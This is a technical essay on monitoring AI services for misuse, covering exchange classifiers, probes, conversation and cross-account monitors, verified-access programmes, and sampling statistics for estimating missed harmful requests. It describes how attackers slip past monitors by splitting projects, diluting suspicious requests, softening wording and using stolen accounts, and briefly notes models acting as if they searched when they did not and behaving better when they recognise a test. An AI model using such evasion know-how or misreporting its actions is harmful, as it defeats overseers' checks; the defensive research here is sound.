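Readable reasoning helps least against a well-disguised request, because a model that has been deceived will honestly describe an innocent task. A monitor should therefore let reasoning raise its suspicion but never lower it, as with the labels that tools give themselves. Auto mode's classifier ignores the reasoning, so it misses any admissions there. An operator could catch those admissions without letting innocent-sounding reasoning lower suspicion by running one monitor on actions alone and another on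 the full record, then reviewing anything that either flags.

### Comparing the costs

The published costs use different baselines, so the table supports only a rough comparison.

| Check | Reported cost | Disguise most likely to succeed |
|---|---|---|
| Exchange classifier on everything | 1.5 times as much as the older classifiers | A project split into ordinary requests |
| Probe followed by an exchange classifier | 3.5% as much as the older classifiers | Content that never raises the probe's score |
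| Safe-completion training | Extra work during training, with no second model reading each request | An ordinary answer with a harmful use |
| Self-assessment | Less than 2% of the computing used for answers | A story that deceives the model both times |
| OpenAI's monitoring of all tool use | "Significant" | A deceived agent that follows its instructions faithfully |

The probe-based system adds roughly 0.8% to the cost of running the model, assuming the older classifiers in the table added about 23%, as Anthropic's original ones did. That would make it cheaper than self-assessment, although it covers a much narrower range of harms. The two would also work well together, since a probe-based system can stop a dangerous answer immediately and self-assessment can check for other kinds of misuse later.

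Which of these checks a company can use depends on whether it runs the model itself. A probe needs the model's internal activity, and self-assessment that takes little compute needs the stored results from the model's last answer. A company that buys access to someone else's model may have neither. It can still run an exchange classifier on the text, or pay for a second call that asks a model to assess the conversation. If reading every exchange twice costs too much, the company should try a smaller classifier before it exempts any category of traffic, because even a weak check on low-risk requests raises *L* above zero.

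## Using history, accounts and verified identity

Checking each exchange separately does not help when each one is harmless and the danger comes from combining them. The person who blew up a vehicle outside a Las Vegas hotel in January 2025 had asked ChatGPT, among other things, whether fireworks were legal in Arizona. No service has a good reason to refuse that question. *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025) cites the case and measures how little a single request can reveal.

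Researchers gave Llama Guard, a safety classifier from Meta, small questions made by splitting up larger ones, some of which were prohibited and some permitted. They scored it by AUC, the probability that a classifier rates a random harmful item above a random harmless one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Llama Guard scored 0.60. Training it on the same kind of questions raised this to 0.76, while similar training on jailbreak prompts gave 0.89.

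Other requests, such as those for help with penetration testing, are complete in themselves but may be lawful or criminal depending on who is asking. The service needs to know who the requester is to judge these requests, whereas a record of earlier requests can be enough to expose a split project.

### Watching a whole conversation

The simplest remedy is to reread the conversation after each new message. Chen and colleagues published a monitor that does this in 2025, along with a dataset of harmful projects split into harmless-looking requests. In *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026) turned the dataset's 582 harmful projects and 583 harmless ones into full conversations between a user and an agent. Each harmful project had three to thirteen requests.

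The table compares four monitors, each allowed to flag up to 10% of harmless conversations. A flag is well timed if it comes after the agent first commits to something harmful and before the agent completes the overall goal. The researchers chose the best threshold for each column separately.

| What the monitor judges | Harmful conversations flagged | First flag well timed |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's current message alone | 78.4% | 33.4% |
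| All the tasks so far, taken together | 95.6% | 16.6% |
| The agent's latest action, given the whole conversation | 94.3% | 43.3% |
| Key quotations picked out of the conversation | 93.2% | 49.5% |

Almost all the badly timed flags came too early. The monitor that judged all the tasks together often flagged the user's message just before the agent's first harmful step, so the 16.6% figure understates how good its timing was. An early flag is a good reason to watch a conversation more closely, but it only weakly supports ending it.

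With most of the models tested, monitors that judged the agent's actions also flagged 28% to 48% of conversations in which the agent refused at the first harmful step and no harm happened. Pramod and colleagues count these as false alarms, but a refused request is useful evidence for an operator keeping a record of an account, since some people reword their request after a refusal and try again. The operator can log the attempt without blocking anything.

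These results are optimistic for a live service. One AI model wrote all the agents' messages and the tools' replies, and the users did not adapt to the monitor. A 10% false-positive rate is also about 200 times the share of ordinary traffic that Anthropic's probe-based system refuses.

### How five low scores become an alert

Suppose a classifier scores each request from 0 to 1 and blocks anything at 0.8 or above. Someone sends five requests that score 0.3 each, so all five go through. Their scores total 1.5, so a monitor with a threshold of 1.4 for the total would raise an alert.

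Suppose the same person spreads the five requests evenly among 95 innocent ones that each score 0.02. The result depends on how the monitor combines the scores.

| Method | Alert level | Five requests alone | Five among 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest single score | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Average of all scores | 0.25 | 0.3 | 0.034 |
| Sum of the latest 20 scores | 1.4 | 1.5 | 0.68 |
| Sum of the five highest scores | 1.4 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

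The innocent requests lower the average score and push the earlier suspicious requests out of the 20-request window. Only the sum of the five highest scores still reaches its alert level.

Brown and colleagues found the same weakness in a monitor that read a user's most recent requests. It worked when about half of those requests were harmful and failed when innocent ones filled the window. Their replacement keeps each user's 30 most suspicious requests, however old, and asks a model to judge them together. In tests on simulated users with 10 to 400 earlier requests, this raised the AUC from 0.71 to 0.86 with a large general model, but only from 0.76 to 0.79 with a small specialised classifier. The large model may have been better at recognising how the requests were related. Diluting harmful requests with many innocent ones still caused many more false positives with every classifier.

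Keeping the highest scores makes false alerts more likely for honest people who use a service heavily. If 1% of an honest user's requests score 0.3, the chance of at least five such requests is about 0.3% after 100 requests and 56% after 500. The alert should therefore lead to a closer reading of those requests rather than an automatic block.

### Following an account between sessions

A conversation monitor loses its evidence when the user opens a new session. Isak and Dressman (2026), in *Magnet*, propose keeping a record of what each account has obtained. Experts first list the components that each type of attack requires. After every session, a model reads the AI's outputs and marks each component as present (1) or absent (0). The account's record combines the sessions with a logical "or":

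record = session 1 OR session 2 OR session 3 …

If an attack needs four components, each session is recorded as four digits, with a 1 for each component the AI produced. Three sessions of 1000, 0010 and 1000 give the account a combined record of 1010, so it has two of the four components. Getting the first component twice makes no difference. The system flags the account when it has a preset share of the components for any attack. The model reads only what the AI produced, so the user's stated purpose does not affect the record.

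In a test with 336 scenarios, judging each session separately caught 44.6% of attacks. A monitor that read the 20 most suspicious messages from all of a user's sessions caught 72.0%, and Magnet caught 75.0%, so most of the improvement came from looking across sessions. Magnet's advantage was larger when the researchers filled the history with 25 copies of one attack session. It then caught 66% of attacks, compared with 43% for the monitor that ranked messages.

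The study covered only two kinds of attack, and Magnet can't recognise an attack whose components nobody has listed. Its record also never shrinks, so honest users gradually collect components too. If a developer has a 5% chance each month of obtaining each of four components for ordinary reasons, and the system flags anyone with at least three, the chance of wrongly flagging them is about 1 in 2,000 after one month and 25% after a year. Letting old entries expire would reduce these errors but would help an attacker who is willing to wait.

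### Linking separate accounts

Someone can also divide a project among several accounts, like the Iranian malware developer who used 16 single-person organisations. Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, look for such projects by grouping similar requests from all users as they arrive:

1. An ordinary monitor scores each request for suspicion.
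2. The system converts the text into numbers that represent its meaning and finds the closest groups of earlier requests.
3. It adds up the highest scores in a group, as in the five-request example.
4. If the total is high enough, or the new request is suspicious by itself, a language model reads the related requests together and decides whether to refuse the new one.

The team hid cyberattacks in simulated traffic. With 100 harmless conversations for each harmful one, the system caught 65.8% of attacks and wrongly refused something in 1.47% of harmless conversations. An ordinary monitor with the same false-positive rate caught 55%. When the ratio was ten to one, the system caught 81% to 87% of attacks, with false-positive rates of 2.4% to 3.1%. About 99% of requests had almost no extra delay, because the language model rarely had to read a group.

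Six testers then spent two months attacking the system. They found that it could put related requests into different groups, and that ambiguous old requests kept causing false alarms. The team changed the design to compare each request with several groups and to remove duplicates. The system also caught people who tried variations of the same jailbreak from different accounts, which it was not designed to do.

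Harm is much rarer in real traffic than in these simulations. At a 1.47% false-positive rate, a service with a million harmless conversations would interrupt 14,700 of them. Operators would do better to use the groups to choose which accounts to investigate, as Anthropic does with its self-assessment flags.

*TwinGate* (2026) also keeps one history of requests from all users without relying on account identity. But Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026) prove in *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* that an operator cannot tell from request history alone which unlinked accounts are sharing answers, so the operator must either link accounts reliably or make new ones hard to get. Identity checks can help with both.

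### Replacing a claimed purpose with a checked identity

Under the earlier rule for setting a boundary, an operator should block any request with more than about a 0.1% chance of being harmful if allowing a harmful request would be 1,000 times as bad as blocking a harmless one. Suppose 1 in 200 requests for exploit code from unknown users is harmful (0.5%), compared with 1 in 5,000 from verified security testers (0.02%). The operator should block the requests from unknown users and allow those from the testers. A statement such as "I am a security tester" could not justify this difference, since anyone can write it.

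Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program now has three tiers, which Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* describes.

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work it unlocks | Incident response, malware analysis, confirming vulnerabilities | Authorised penetration testing and exploit development | Authorised testing of critical systems, such as power grids |
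| Who can apply | Individuals and organisations on paid plans | Organisations | Organisations, which Anthropic reviews with the US government |
| What they must show | Identity, a description of their work, and basic account security | Also a professional record, background checks, and controls on devices and networks | Also authority to test such systems, and work that Red Team Access does not cover |
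| Users covered | No default limit | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks, but currently longer | None |

Individuals need a physical government ID and may have to take a live selfie. Organisations provide their registration details and attest to their security controls. The attestation could be false, but a named organisation would then risk losing its access.

Members still face some scrutiny. Anthropic bans extortion, denial-of-service attacks and mass destruction of data in every tier. Its classifiers may still block permitted work, and by default it retains members' data and has people review automated safety flags. It can also narrow or withdraw access. Members get the same biology safeguards as other users, because a penetration tester's credentials are not evidence of why they are asking about viruses.

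OpenAI launched Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026 with automated identity checks and later added higher tiers for people who provide more proof, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models*. Individuals go through a government ID check and "know your customer" checks like those banks use. Organisations fill in an OpenAI application form with a contact, a professional use and a set of attestations. Members could use models such as GPT-5.4-Cyber, which OpenAI restricted to verified defenders. OpenAI now calls the programme Daybreak Access, with tiers named Blue and Red. Its help page covers unexpected cyber safety messages, so approval does not remove every check.

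Less information is available about biology. An IntuitionLabs report describes Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program as invitation-only for vetted researchers. If so, a biologist whose work the classifier blocks cannot simply apply.

### Stricter refusals for flagged users

Information about a user can also justify more caution. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra to refuse a wider range of dual-use requests from users it has flagged as potentially high-risk. Suppose a dual-use question is harmful 0.01% of the time when ordinary users ask it and 2% of the time when flagged users do. Under the 0.1% rule, Astra should answer the ordinary users and refuse the flagged ones.

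This lets a service act on suspicion without closing an account, while most users keep the more helpful model. It also means the service treats any account it hasn't flagged as low-risk. A flagged user may regain that status by opening a new account, unless the service can link it to the old one.

A wrongful flag can do more damage than a wrongful block because it affects many later requests. If someone asks 50 dual-use questions a year and the stricter setting for flagged users refuses an additional 40% of them, one wrongful flag causes 20 extra refusals a year. An operator should therefore record why it flagged a user, let the flag expire and offer a way to appeal.

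### Stolen accounts, rented accounts and insiders

A verified account is valuable to a criminal because it gets past blocks that apply to everyone else. If criminals controlled 1 in 500 verified accounts and used them as often as their owners did, at least 0.2% of requests from verified accounts would come from criminals. In the exploit-code example, that would exceed the 0.1% limit, and the operator would have to block verified testers too.

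Both companies have responded with stronger login requirements. Since September 1, 2026, individual members of OpenAI's programme have needed a passkey stored on a physical device, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*. Members without one return to standard access. Anthropic already requires phishing-resistant logins for its two higher tiers, and will require them for Defense Access from December 15. Until then, Defense Access members can use API keys, which let programs connect to Claude. They must replace these keys at least every seven days, but a thief could still do a great deal with one in that time.

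A passkey does not stop its owner from renting out access. Anthropic forbids members from serving customers without separate approval. In an approved managed service, the member's staff operate the model and review the work before the customer sees it, so the customer never writes a prompt. Account monitoring is still necessary to catch members who break the rule. A sudden change in subjects, working hours or locations could justify asking for the login again.

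Insiders are harder to detect because their identities are real and their jobs may involve writing exploits. Anthropic limits the number of users in its higher tiers, restricts access to the team named in the application and requires background checks. Internal test teams must also confirm that someone with authority over the target system approves each test in advance. These measures don't let a classifier tell whether a target is approved.

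An operator could address this by limiting permission to a list of approved targets and blocking network connections to anything else. Anthropic already requires outbound network controls in its higher tiers, but the customer runs them. Even with perfect controls, an insider could copy a finished exploit and use it elsewhere.

### Privacy and data retention

Monitoring accounts over time requires keeping information about their past use, and most of the people monitored have done nothing wrong. When a service groups requests across accounts, one customer's confidential work may also affect whether it refuses another customer's request.

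Storing less text would help. Magnet could keep a short list of components instead of full conversations, and a score-based monitor could keep only the most suspicious requests. But without the original text, a reviewer could not tell whether a mark was correct, and a wrongly flagged user would find it harder to appeal.

Anthropic requires data retention in its cyber programme, but organisations that already have an exemption for its Fable or Mythos models can use the programme internally without it. Amazon Bedrock does not yet support the human review that Anthropic normally requires, so for now only organisations with an exemption can use the programme there. Every member on Bedrock therefore has powerful tools and less scrutiny than members elsewhere.

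Anthropic plans a system called Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which will let eligible organisations store the data in cloud systems they control. This would protect trade secrets better, but an insider with enough access could alter the evidence. The operator could reduce that risk by keeping a cryptographic fingerprint of each record, which would show whether the record had been changed without exposing its contents.

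### Delay and unequal access

Experiences of the application process vary widely. A researcher writing for AppSec Santa (2026) was blocked in the morning and approved by Anthropic's programme that afternoon. In November, a product engineer in Estonia gave a much angrier account in techtipsy's *Fuck your AI safeguards* (2026). Claude Code had found a security flaw in the engineer's own product, but the safeguards stopped it partway through the fix. The engineer objected to waiting for approval, handing over a passport and giving up data retention exemptions. The open-weight model GLM 5.3 then confirmed the flaw and helped fix it.

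The complaint about exemptions is only partly right, since some organisations can keep theirs. The objection to delay is stronger, because even Anthropic's two-day target is too slow for someone responding to an attack. Organisations that may need access should therefore apply before an emergency. techtipsy also argues, as Bianco does, that attackers can use open models with few restrictions instead.

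Larger and better-known organisations can reach the higher tiers more easily. A testing firm can qualify for Red Team Access with one recognised credential, such as an industry accreditation or a recent credit for finding a published vulnerability. A smaller firm without one must have been registered for at least a year, employ two certified testers, publish information about its services and supply a recent client reference or similar document. Individuals cannot apply for this tier.

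Location can also count against an applicant. According to an October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* page, the company considers local law and the risks that someone could divert the technology or force a member to hand over access. The company is also more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers. These risks are real, but an honest hospital security team has little control over the government of the country it works in.

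Anthropic replies that it wants to give defenders these tools as widely as it responsibly can, and that it is working with the US government to make more organisations eligible at home and abroad. Applicants waiting for a higher tier can use a lower one if they qualify for it. OpenAI also promises to keep expanding its programme, with stronger safeguards for more capable models. If the companies published approval rates and waiting times by country and size of organisation, outsiders could check whether access is widening.

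Some small teams could also prove that they control a system instead of proving who they are. Website owners already do this for other services by placing a code on their site. An AI service could use the same method to allow a security test of that site alone. It would have to allow only low-risk tests, because an intruder who had taken over the site could place the code too.

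## Measuring what slips through

A company can verify its users, link their accounts and retrain its classifier without learning how many harmful requests still get the low-risk label. The people who send these requests won't report them, and the requests skip the stronger checks. To estimate the number, the company can test the classifier before release on requests it knows are harmful, then have reviewers read a random sample of live requests labelled low-risk.

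### Testing the same goal in different forms

Before release, the operator writes a set of harmful goals and tests each one in paired requests. One request states the goal plainly, and the other presents it as an ordinary task that the service handles, such as translation or coding. This is repeated for each kind of task. Because the goal stays the same, a consistent change in the risk label comes from the presentation.

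Rewording a request can accidentally change its meaning, so each paraphrase has to be compared with the original. *Guarding the Meaning* (2025) tests whether safety classifiers give paraphrases the same score, and it uses an AI judge to discard any paraphrase whose meaning has changed.

The basic measure is the flip rate, the share of items whose label changes between versions. A negative flip is a change from the right label to the wrong one. *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (She, Peterson and colleagues, 2025) used both measures to test five classifiers on 6,795 harmful questions. Adding harmless Wikipedia passages to the questions changed 10.9% of the labels on average, and 72% of the changes were negative. The passages imitated what happens when a service looks up documents to help answer a question, and nobody was trying to mislead the classifiers.

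Here are invented results for 200 harmful goals:

| | Task version flagged | Task version called low-risk |
|---|---|---|
| Plain version flagged | 120 | 60 |
| Plain version called low-risk | 5 | 15 |

The classifier catches 180 of the plain versions (90%) and 125 of the task versions (62.5%). The flip rate is 32.5% (65 of 200 pairs), and 60 of the 65 flips are negative. Chance cannot plausibly explain a split this uneven. If only eight labels had flipped, six of them negative, a split at least that uneven would occur by chance about 29% of the time, and the operator would need more pairs to rule chance out.

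Recall means little without a fixed false-positive rate, because a classifier that flags everything has perfect recall. The operator should use the same threshold for every task type, set so that the classifier flags, for example, 1% of ordinary traffic. The test should also include harmless requests of each type, because a classifier that flags 1% of all traffic might flag 20% of harmless translations.

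### Catching the requests that the model would answer

In *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, Karne (2026) ran a paired test on a model and the classifiers meant to protect it. Karne took 647 harmful requests from three public benchmarks and prepared blunt, direct and indirect versions of each. The indirect version implies the aim without stating it. AI judges and human annotators checked that all three versions asked for the same thing. Each classifier's threshold allowed it to flag 1% of 10,000 harmless prompts from real chats.

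| Classifier | Blunt requests flagged | Direct requests flagged | Indirect requests flagged | Indirect requests flagged, counting only those the model answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 94% | 77% | 15% | 4% |
| Qwen3Guard | 99% | 89% | 40% | 26% |
| WildGuard | 99% | 88% | 54% | 47% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 76% | 74% | 59% | 55% |

Softer wording also made the model, Gemma-4-31B-IT, more likely to help. With eight attempts at each request, it answered 12 of the blunt versions at least once and 340 of the indirect ones. For 344 requests, the model refused the blunt version but answered a softer one. Two AI graders both found at least one harmful answer for 86% of these requests.

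With gpt-oss-safeguard, the share of requests that got past both the classifier and the model rose from about 1% for blunt wording to 24% for indirect wording. A test that used only blunt requests would have ranked this classifier last of the four, although it had the fewest indirect requests get past both classifier and model.

As with self-assessment, the most useful figure is recall on the requests the model answers, so an operator should run the test requests through the model as well as the classifier. Adding another classifier may not help much. Karne tested pairs of monitors that flagged a request whenever either monitor did. At a combined false-positive rate of 1%, no pair was better than the best single monitor. In most pairs, both monitors missed the same requests more often than chance would predict.

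Better training data helped more. Qwen3Guard's recall on requests that the model answered rose from 24% to 42% after training on the harmful requests in their original wording, and to 98% after training on all three wordings. The classifier with 98% recall also flagged more harmless text. When the training data also included harmless requests in all three wordings, recall was 89%.

The experiment changed only how openly a request stated its aim. An operator still has to test translation, coding and the other forms its own users can choose.

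### Keeping whole task types out of training

A classifier trained on reworded requests may learn only the particular rewordings in its training data, and a test that uses the same ones will overstate its ability. To avoid this, the operator can leave one task type out of training, test on that type, and repeat for each of the others. The operator can still train the released classifier on all the data. The held-out results estimate how well it will handle a kind of task that nobody anticipated.

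In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) measured how much benchmarks exaggerate the performance of activation probes that look for malicious prompts. The study used 18 datasets containing 105,000 prompts. A probe on a small Llama model had an AUC of 0.996 when training and test prompts came from the same datasets, but 0.912 when Fomin held out one whole dataset at a time for testing. Across four models, the drop ranged from 8.0 to 16.5 percentage points.

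The probes could score well in the easier test by recognising where a prompt came from. A separate classifier correctly identified a prompt's dataset 96.6% of the time. Eleven of the datasets contained only malicious prompts or only harmless ones, so recognising the dataset's style was enough to label those prompts correctly. Seven standard methods for making classifiers generalise better failed to close the gap.

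An average also hides large differences between types of attack. At false-positive rates of 3% to 4%, Llama Guard caught 97% of plain harmful requests but only 29% of jailbreaks, while the held-out probe caught 65% of plain harmful requests and 60% of jailbreaks. An operator worried about jailbreaks could wrongly choose Llama Guard by looking only at the results for plain requests.

Performance doesn't always drop sharply on unfamiliar subjects. *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety* (2026) reports that a classifier trained without certain risk topics did about as well on them in three out of four cases, and auto mode's classifier performed better on Apollo Research's attacks that Anthropic had not seen. The operator has to run the held-out test to find out how its own classifier performs. Fomin warns that even a good result does not measure resistance to people who study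 the classifier and adapt to it, so skilled testers still need to attack the system.

### What held-out categories mean for claims about safety routing

A safety router is worth using only if it does better than sending every request to the best single model. Researchers sometimes pick that model using the test results, which gives it an unfair advantage because an operator has to choose before the requests arrive.

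Bhatti and Vaddina measured this advantage in *False Floors* by comparing the best single model chosen using the test data with the best one chosen using the training data. The table shows the difference in harm, where 0.01 means one more harmful outcome per 100 cases.

| Benchmark | Random split | Whole categories or task groups held out |
|---|---|---|
| HELM Safety (chat) | 0.003 to 0.030 | 0.045 to 0.113 |
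| AgentDojo (agents) | 0.003 to 0.004 | 0.027 to 0.028 |

The lower HELM figures are for a choice between two models, and the higher ones are for a choice among 44. With a random split, the test contains the same categories as the training data, so the model that looked safest in training usually does well again. When the test contains a new category, a different model may be safest, and only someone with the test results can know which.

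Whether a router looks safer than the best single model can depend on how that model is chosen. With 44 models and categories held out, the router had a harm rate of 0.082. Models chosen using the test data gave no harmful answers, while those chosen using the training data had a harm rate of 0.113. The router therefore looks about eight percentage points worse than the first group and three points better than the second.

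Even that three-point gain came from finding a slightly better single model, not from sorting requests. In each round of the test, the router sent every request to one model. Its ability to predict harmful answers also fell sharply, from an AUC of 0.856 with a random split to 0.651 with categories held out.

The direction of the error is certain, because a model chosen from the test results can only look as good as or better than one chosen without them, but the size is less certain. HELM uses two AI judges, and counting only one judge's decisions reduces the 0.113 figure to 0.012. A single category, copyright, also accounts for much of the HELM result. Only three of seven safety datasets met the statistical test Bhatti and Vaddina registered in advance.

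An operator should accept a claim that routing does or does not make a service safer only if the testers chose the comparison model using training data and held out whole categories of requests. The operator should also ask how often the router sent a request to a model other than the comparison model. If it almost never did, the operator could use one model for everything and avoid the risk of misrouting. Random splits are appropriate when a service's future requests will resemble its past ones, but people who disguise requests have good reason to send something new.

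### Grading the request before the answer

*How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse* (Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli, 2026) reports that graders at Scale AI, a company that tests models for developers, score what the user asked for before they read the model's answer. Reading the answer first can bias them, because the same request looks more malicious when the answer is dangerous than when it is harmless. They then score how much the answer helped by asking what the user would still have to supply to cause harm.

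An operator testing triage should compare the classifier's label with the score for the request alone. The answer then helps locate any other failure.

| Request | Label | Answer | What failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | Low-risk | Refusal | The classifier |
| Harmful | Low-risk | Working help | The classifier and the model |
| Harmful | High-risk | Working help | The model and the stronger checks |
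| Defensive | Low-risk | Working attack code | The model |
| Harmless | High-risk | Refusal | The classifier and the model |

Without separate scores, the first row would look like a success because the model produced nothing harmful. But the classifier's error would remain, and a later model that refused less reliably would expose it.

In September 2026, Scale AI gave six models 1,849 cybersecurity prompts written by people, covering eight types of attacker capability and 20 tactics for getting a model to cooperate. An AI judge counted an answer as a violation if it was offensive in purpose and specific enough to act on. An open-weight model did worst, with violations on 44% of prompts. Every closed frontier model stayed below 16%, and the best two stayed below 1%. These figures count harmful answers, so they don't show whether any triage classifier recognised the prompts. An operator running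 a similar test would also need to log the classifier's label for each prompt.

Oathout and colleagues use the two scores together to decide how serious a finding is, whereas Anthropic's severity scale grades a bypass technique. For example, a working scanner is a medium finding if the user asked to check their own code and a critical one if the user named a target. Graders score a conversation as a whole, so they can catch a tool delivered in three harmless-looking parts. They also ignore cover stories and score what the user requested. This makes the grading consistent, but it doesn't distinguish an honest penetration tester from a criminal, so an operator with a verified-access programme needs a separate test for its members.

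The method can also detect excessive caution. The team writes four versions of each topic and checks that the model becomes more careful as the risk rises, so a model that refuses all four fails.

### Reviewing a random sample of the low-risk category

A test before release can include only the disguises that its authors thought of. Random review can find others, because every low-risk request has the same chance of selection however innocent it looks. Let *r* be the share of low-risk requests that reviewers read, *s* the chance that a reviewer recognises a harmful one, and *n* the number of harmful requests in the category. A given harmful request escapes with probability 1 − *rs*, so:

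chance of finding at least one = 1 − (1 − *rs*)ⁿ

The table assumes that reviewers recognise 80% of the harmful requests they read.

| Share reviewed | 1 harmful request | 100 harmful requests | 500 harmful requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.08% | 8% | 33% |
| 1% | 0.8% | 55% | 98% |
| 5% | 4% | 98% | Almost 100% |

Random review is good at discovering a large campaign but rarely stops a single dangerous request. At a 1% review rate, reviewers find their first case after an average of 125 harmful requests. The operator can use that case to search for similar ones and improve the classifier, but the requesters already have the earlier answers.

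The formula also assumes that reviewers have an independent 80% chance of recognising each harmful request they review. But a disguise that fools the classifier may fool the same reviewer every time. Suppose reviewers always recognise four out of five kinds of disguise and never recognise the fifth. Their average recognition rate is still 80%, but their chance of discovering a campaign of 500 requests that all use one kind is about 79%, and further requests cannot raise it above 80%. To measure *s*, the operator can slip known harmful requests of each type into the review queue.

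Reviewers raise false alarms too, which can outnumber the real cases when harm is rare. A second reviewer should confirm each finding before the operator counts it or acts against an account.

### Turning the sample into an error rate

Suppose reviewers read 3,000 random low-risk requests and find nothing harmful. The true rate might still be above zero. If it is *x*, the chance of a clean sample is (1 − *x*)³⁰⁰⁰. Setting this equal to 5% gives:

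*x* = 1 − 0.05^(1/3000) ≈ 0.001

If reviewers find no harmful requests in a sample of 3,000 requests classed as low-risk, the true rate of harmful requests could still be as high as about 0.1%, at the usual 95% confidence level. This limit is roughly three divided by the sample size. It rises to about 0.125% if reviewers recognise only 80% of harmful requests. On a service with a million low-risk requests a day, a rate of 0.1% would mean 1,000 harmful ones. Reviewers would need to find none in a sample of about 300,000 to lower the limit to 1 in 100,000.

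The operator can combine the sample with confirmed flags to estimate recall in live use. Suppose a service receives a million requests a day and flags 10,000, of which 300 prove harmful. Reviewers read 3,000 of the other 990,000 and find two harmful requests. At that rate, the service misses an estimated 660 harmful requests a day, so estimated recall is 300 out of 960, or about 31%.

Two cases are too few for a precise estimate. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 80 to 2,400 missed requests, which puts recall between 11% and 79%. Even the top of that range is below the 90% recall on plainly worded test requests, so the operator would have good reason to suspect that real requests are harder to recognise.

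### Sampling past conversations before a release

OpenAI used uniform sampling to forecast how GPT-5.6 Sol would behave. It took a random sample of eligible ChatGPT conversations with the previous model, GPT-5.5, and had the new model rewrite the last answer in each. An automated grader then looked for content that broke OpenAI's policies. This produced an estimate of 8.6 harassment violations per 100,000 turns. At that rate, a sample of 3,000 turns would contain no violations about 77% of the time, so finding none in a small sample would be weak evidence that the model doesn't produce them.

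This was a forecast of what the model would write, not a review of live requests that a classifier had labeled low-risk. But uniform sampling has the same advantage in both cases, because it doesn't depend on a classifier to choose what to examine. An operator could run its triage classifier on the sampled conversations and count how many of the harmful ones it labels low-risk.

The sample left out conversations with images and conversations from users who had not let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. People with something to hide may be more likely to withhold that permission, so the forecast could understate deliberate misuse. When OpenAI used the method to reproduce GPT-5.5's known rates, the typical estimate was off by a factor of 1.2.

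*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) tested the approach on about 1.3 million conversations from four releases. For kinds of misbehaviour whose frequency changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between models, the simulation predicted the direction of the change correctly 92% of the time, compared with 54% for a collection of difficult prompts that had caused trouble before. Difficult prompts are useful for finding weaknesses but are a poor guide to how often those weaknesses matter.

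For GPT-5.4, the simulation gave a better estimate than a simple guess that nothing would change in only 11 of 20 categories. Its largest error was a factor of 21. It predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 turns of the model using its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for information, but the actual figure was 35.2. The team attributes most of the largest errors to differences between the simulated environment and the real one.

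Using real conversations also avoids the problem that a model may behave better than usual when it recognises an artificial test. A GPT-5.2 detector labelled at least 98.9% of the sessions in each traditional test as tests, but only 5.4% of real conversations. Smaller operators without enough traffic of their own can start with WildChat, a public collection of conversations, though estimates based on it were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent OpenAI data.

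Past conversations can't show how users will change their wording in response to a new safeguard. *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (OpenAI, 2026) presents its method as an addition to targeted tests and deliberate attacks.

### Sampling suspicious requests more heavily

Uniform sampling rarely finds the worst events. A simulation of a million conversations has only about a 10% chance of including a failure that happens once in 10 million. Williams and colleagues suggest taking more samples where failure is likely and then correcting for the uneven sampling. The correction estimates the number of harmful requests in each group separately:

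estimated total = sum over groups of (group size × harmful requests found ÷ requests reviewed)

Suppose 100,000 of the service's 990,000 daily low-risk requests scored just below the classifier's threshold. Reviewers read 2,000 of these and find 10 harmful ones. They also read 1,000 of the remaining 890,000 and find none. The estimate is 100,000 × 10 ÷ 2,000, or 500 missed requests. Treating all 3,000 reviews as one random sample would give 3,300, more than six times as many.

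The clean result from the larger group is weak evidence that the group contains no harmful requests. Even if reviewers find no harm in a thousand requests, the harm rate could still be about 0.3%, or roughly 2,700 requests. The best-disguised requests probably get very low scores, which puts them in this group, so an operator that reviews only borderline cases will miss them.

### How many checks a risky account should get

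An operator may care more about finding a harmful account quickly than about estimating a rate. In *Strong profiling is not mathematically optimal for discovering rare malfeasors* (2009), William Press proved that checking a person with nine times the estimated risk nine times as often is no faster than checking people at random. He was writing about airport security, where the same traveller may be screened many times.

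Suppose exactly one account is harmful. Let *p*ᵢ be the estimated probability that it is account *i*, and *q*ᵢ the probability that any given check selects account *i*. If account *i* is the harmful one, finding it takes an average of 1/*q*ᵢ checks. The expected number of checks is therefore:

*E* = Σ *p*ᵢ / *q*ᵢ

The operator wants the smallest *E*, and the selection probabilities have to add up to 1. *To Catch Terrorists, Think Quantum Mechanically?*, a blog post about Press's result, sets out the derivation. Adding a multiplier *λ* for the constraint and setting the derivative for each account to zero gives −*p*ᵢ/*q*ᵢ² + *λ* = 0, so *q*ᵢ has to be proportional to the square root of *p*ᵢ:

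*q*ᵢ = √*p*ᵢ / Σ √*p*ⱼ

The expected number of checks is then (Σ √*p*ᵢ)². Uniform checking, where every *q*ᵢ is 1/*N*, gives *E* = *N*, the number of accounts. Checking in proportion to risk, where *q*ᵢ equals *p*ᵢ, also gives *E* = *N*, because every term in the sum for *E* is 1. Proportional checking finds a harmful high-risk account sooner, but it repeats so many checks on innocent high-risk accounts that the advantage disappears.

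If 10 of 100 accounts carry half the risk, each of the 10 has a probability of 0.05 and each of the other 90 has about 0.0056. The square-root rule requires (10 × √0.05 + 90 × √0.0056)² = 80 checks on average, compared with 100 for either alternative. Each high-risk account has nine times the risk of a low-risk one but gets only three times as many checks, so three quarters of all checks go to the low-risk group.

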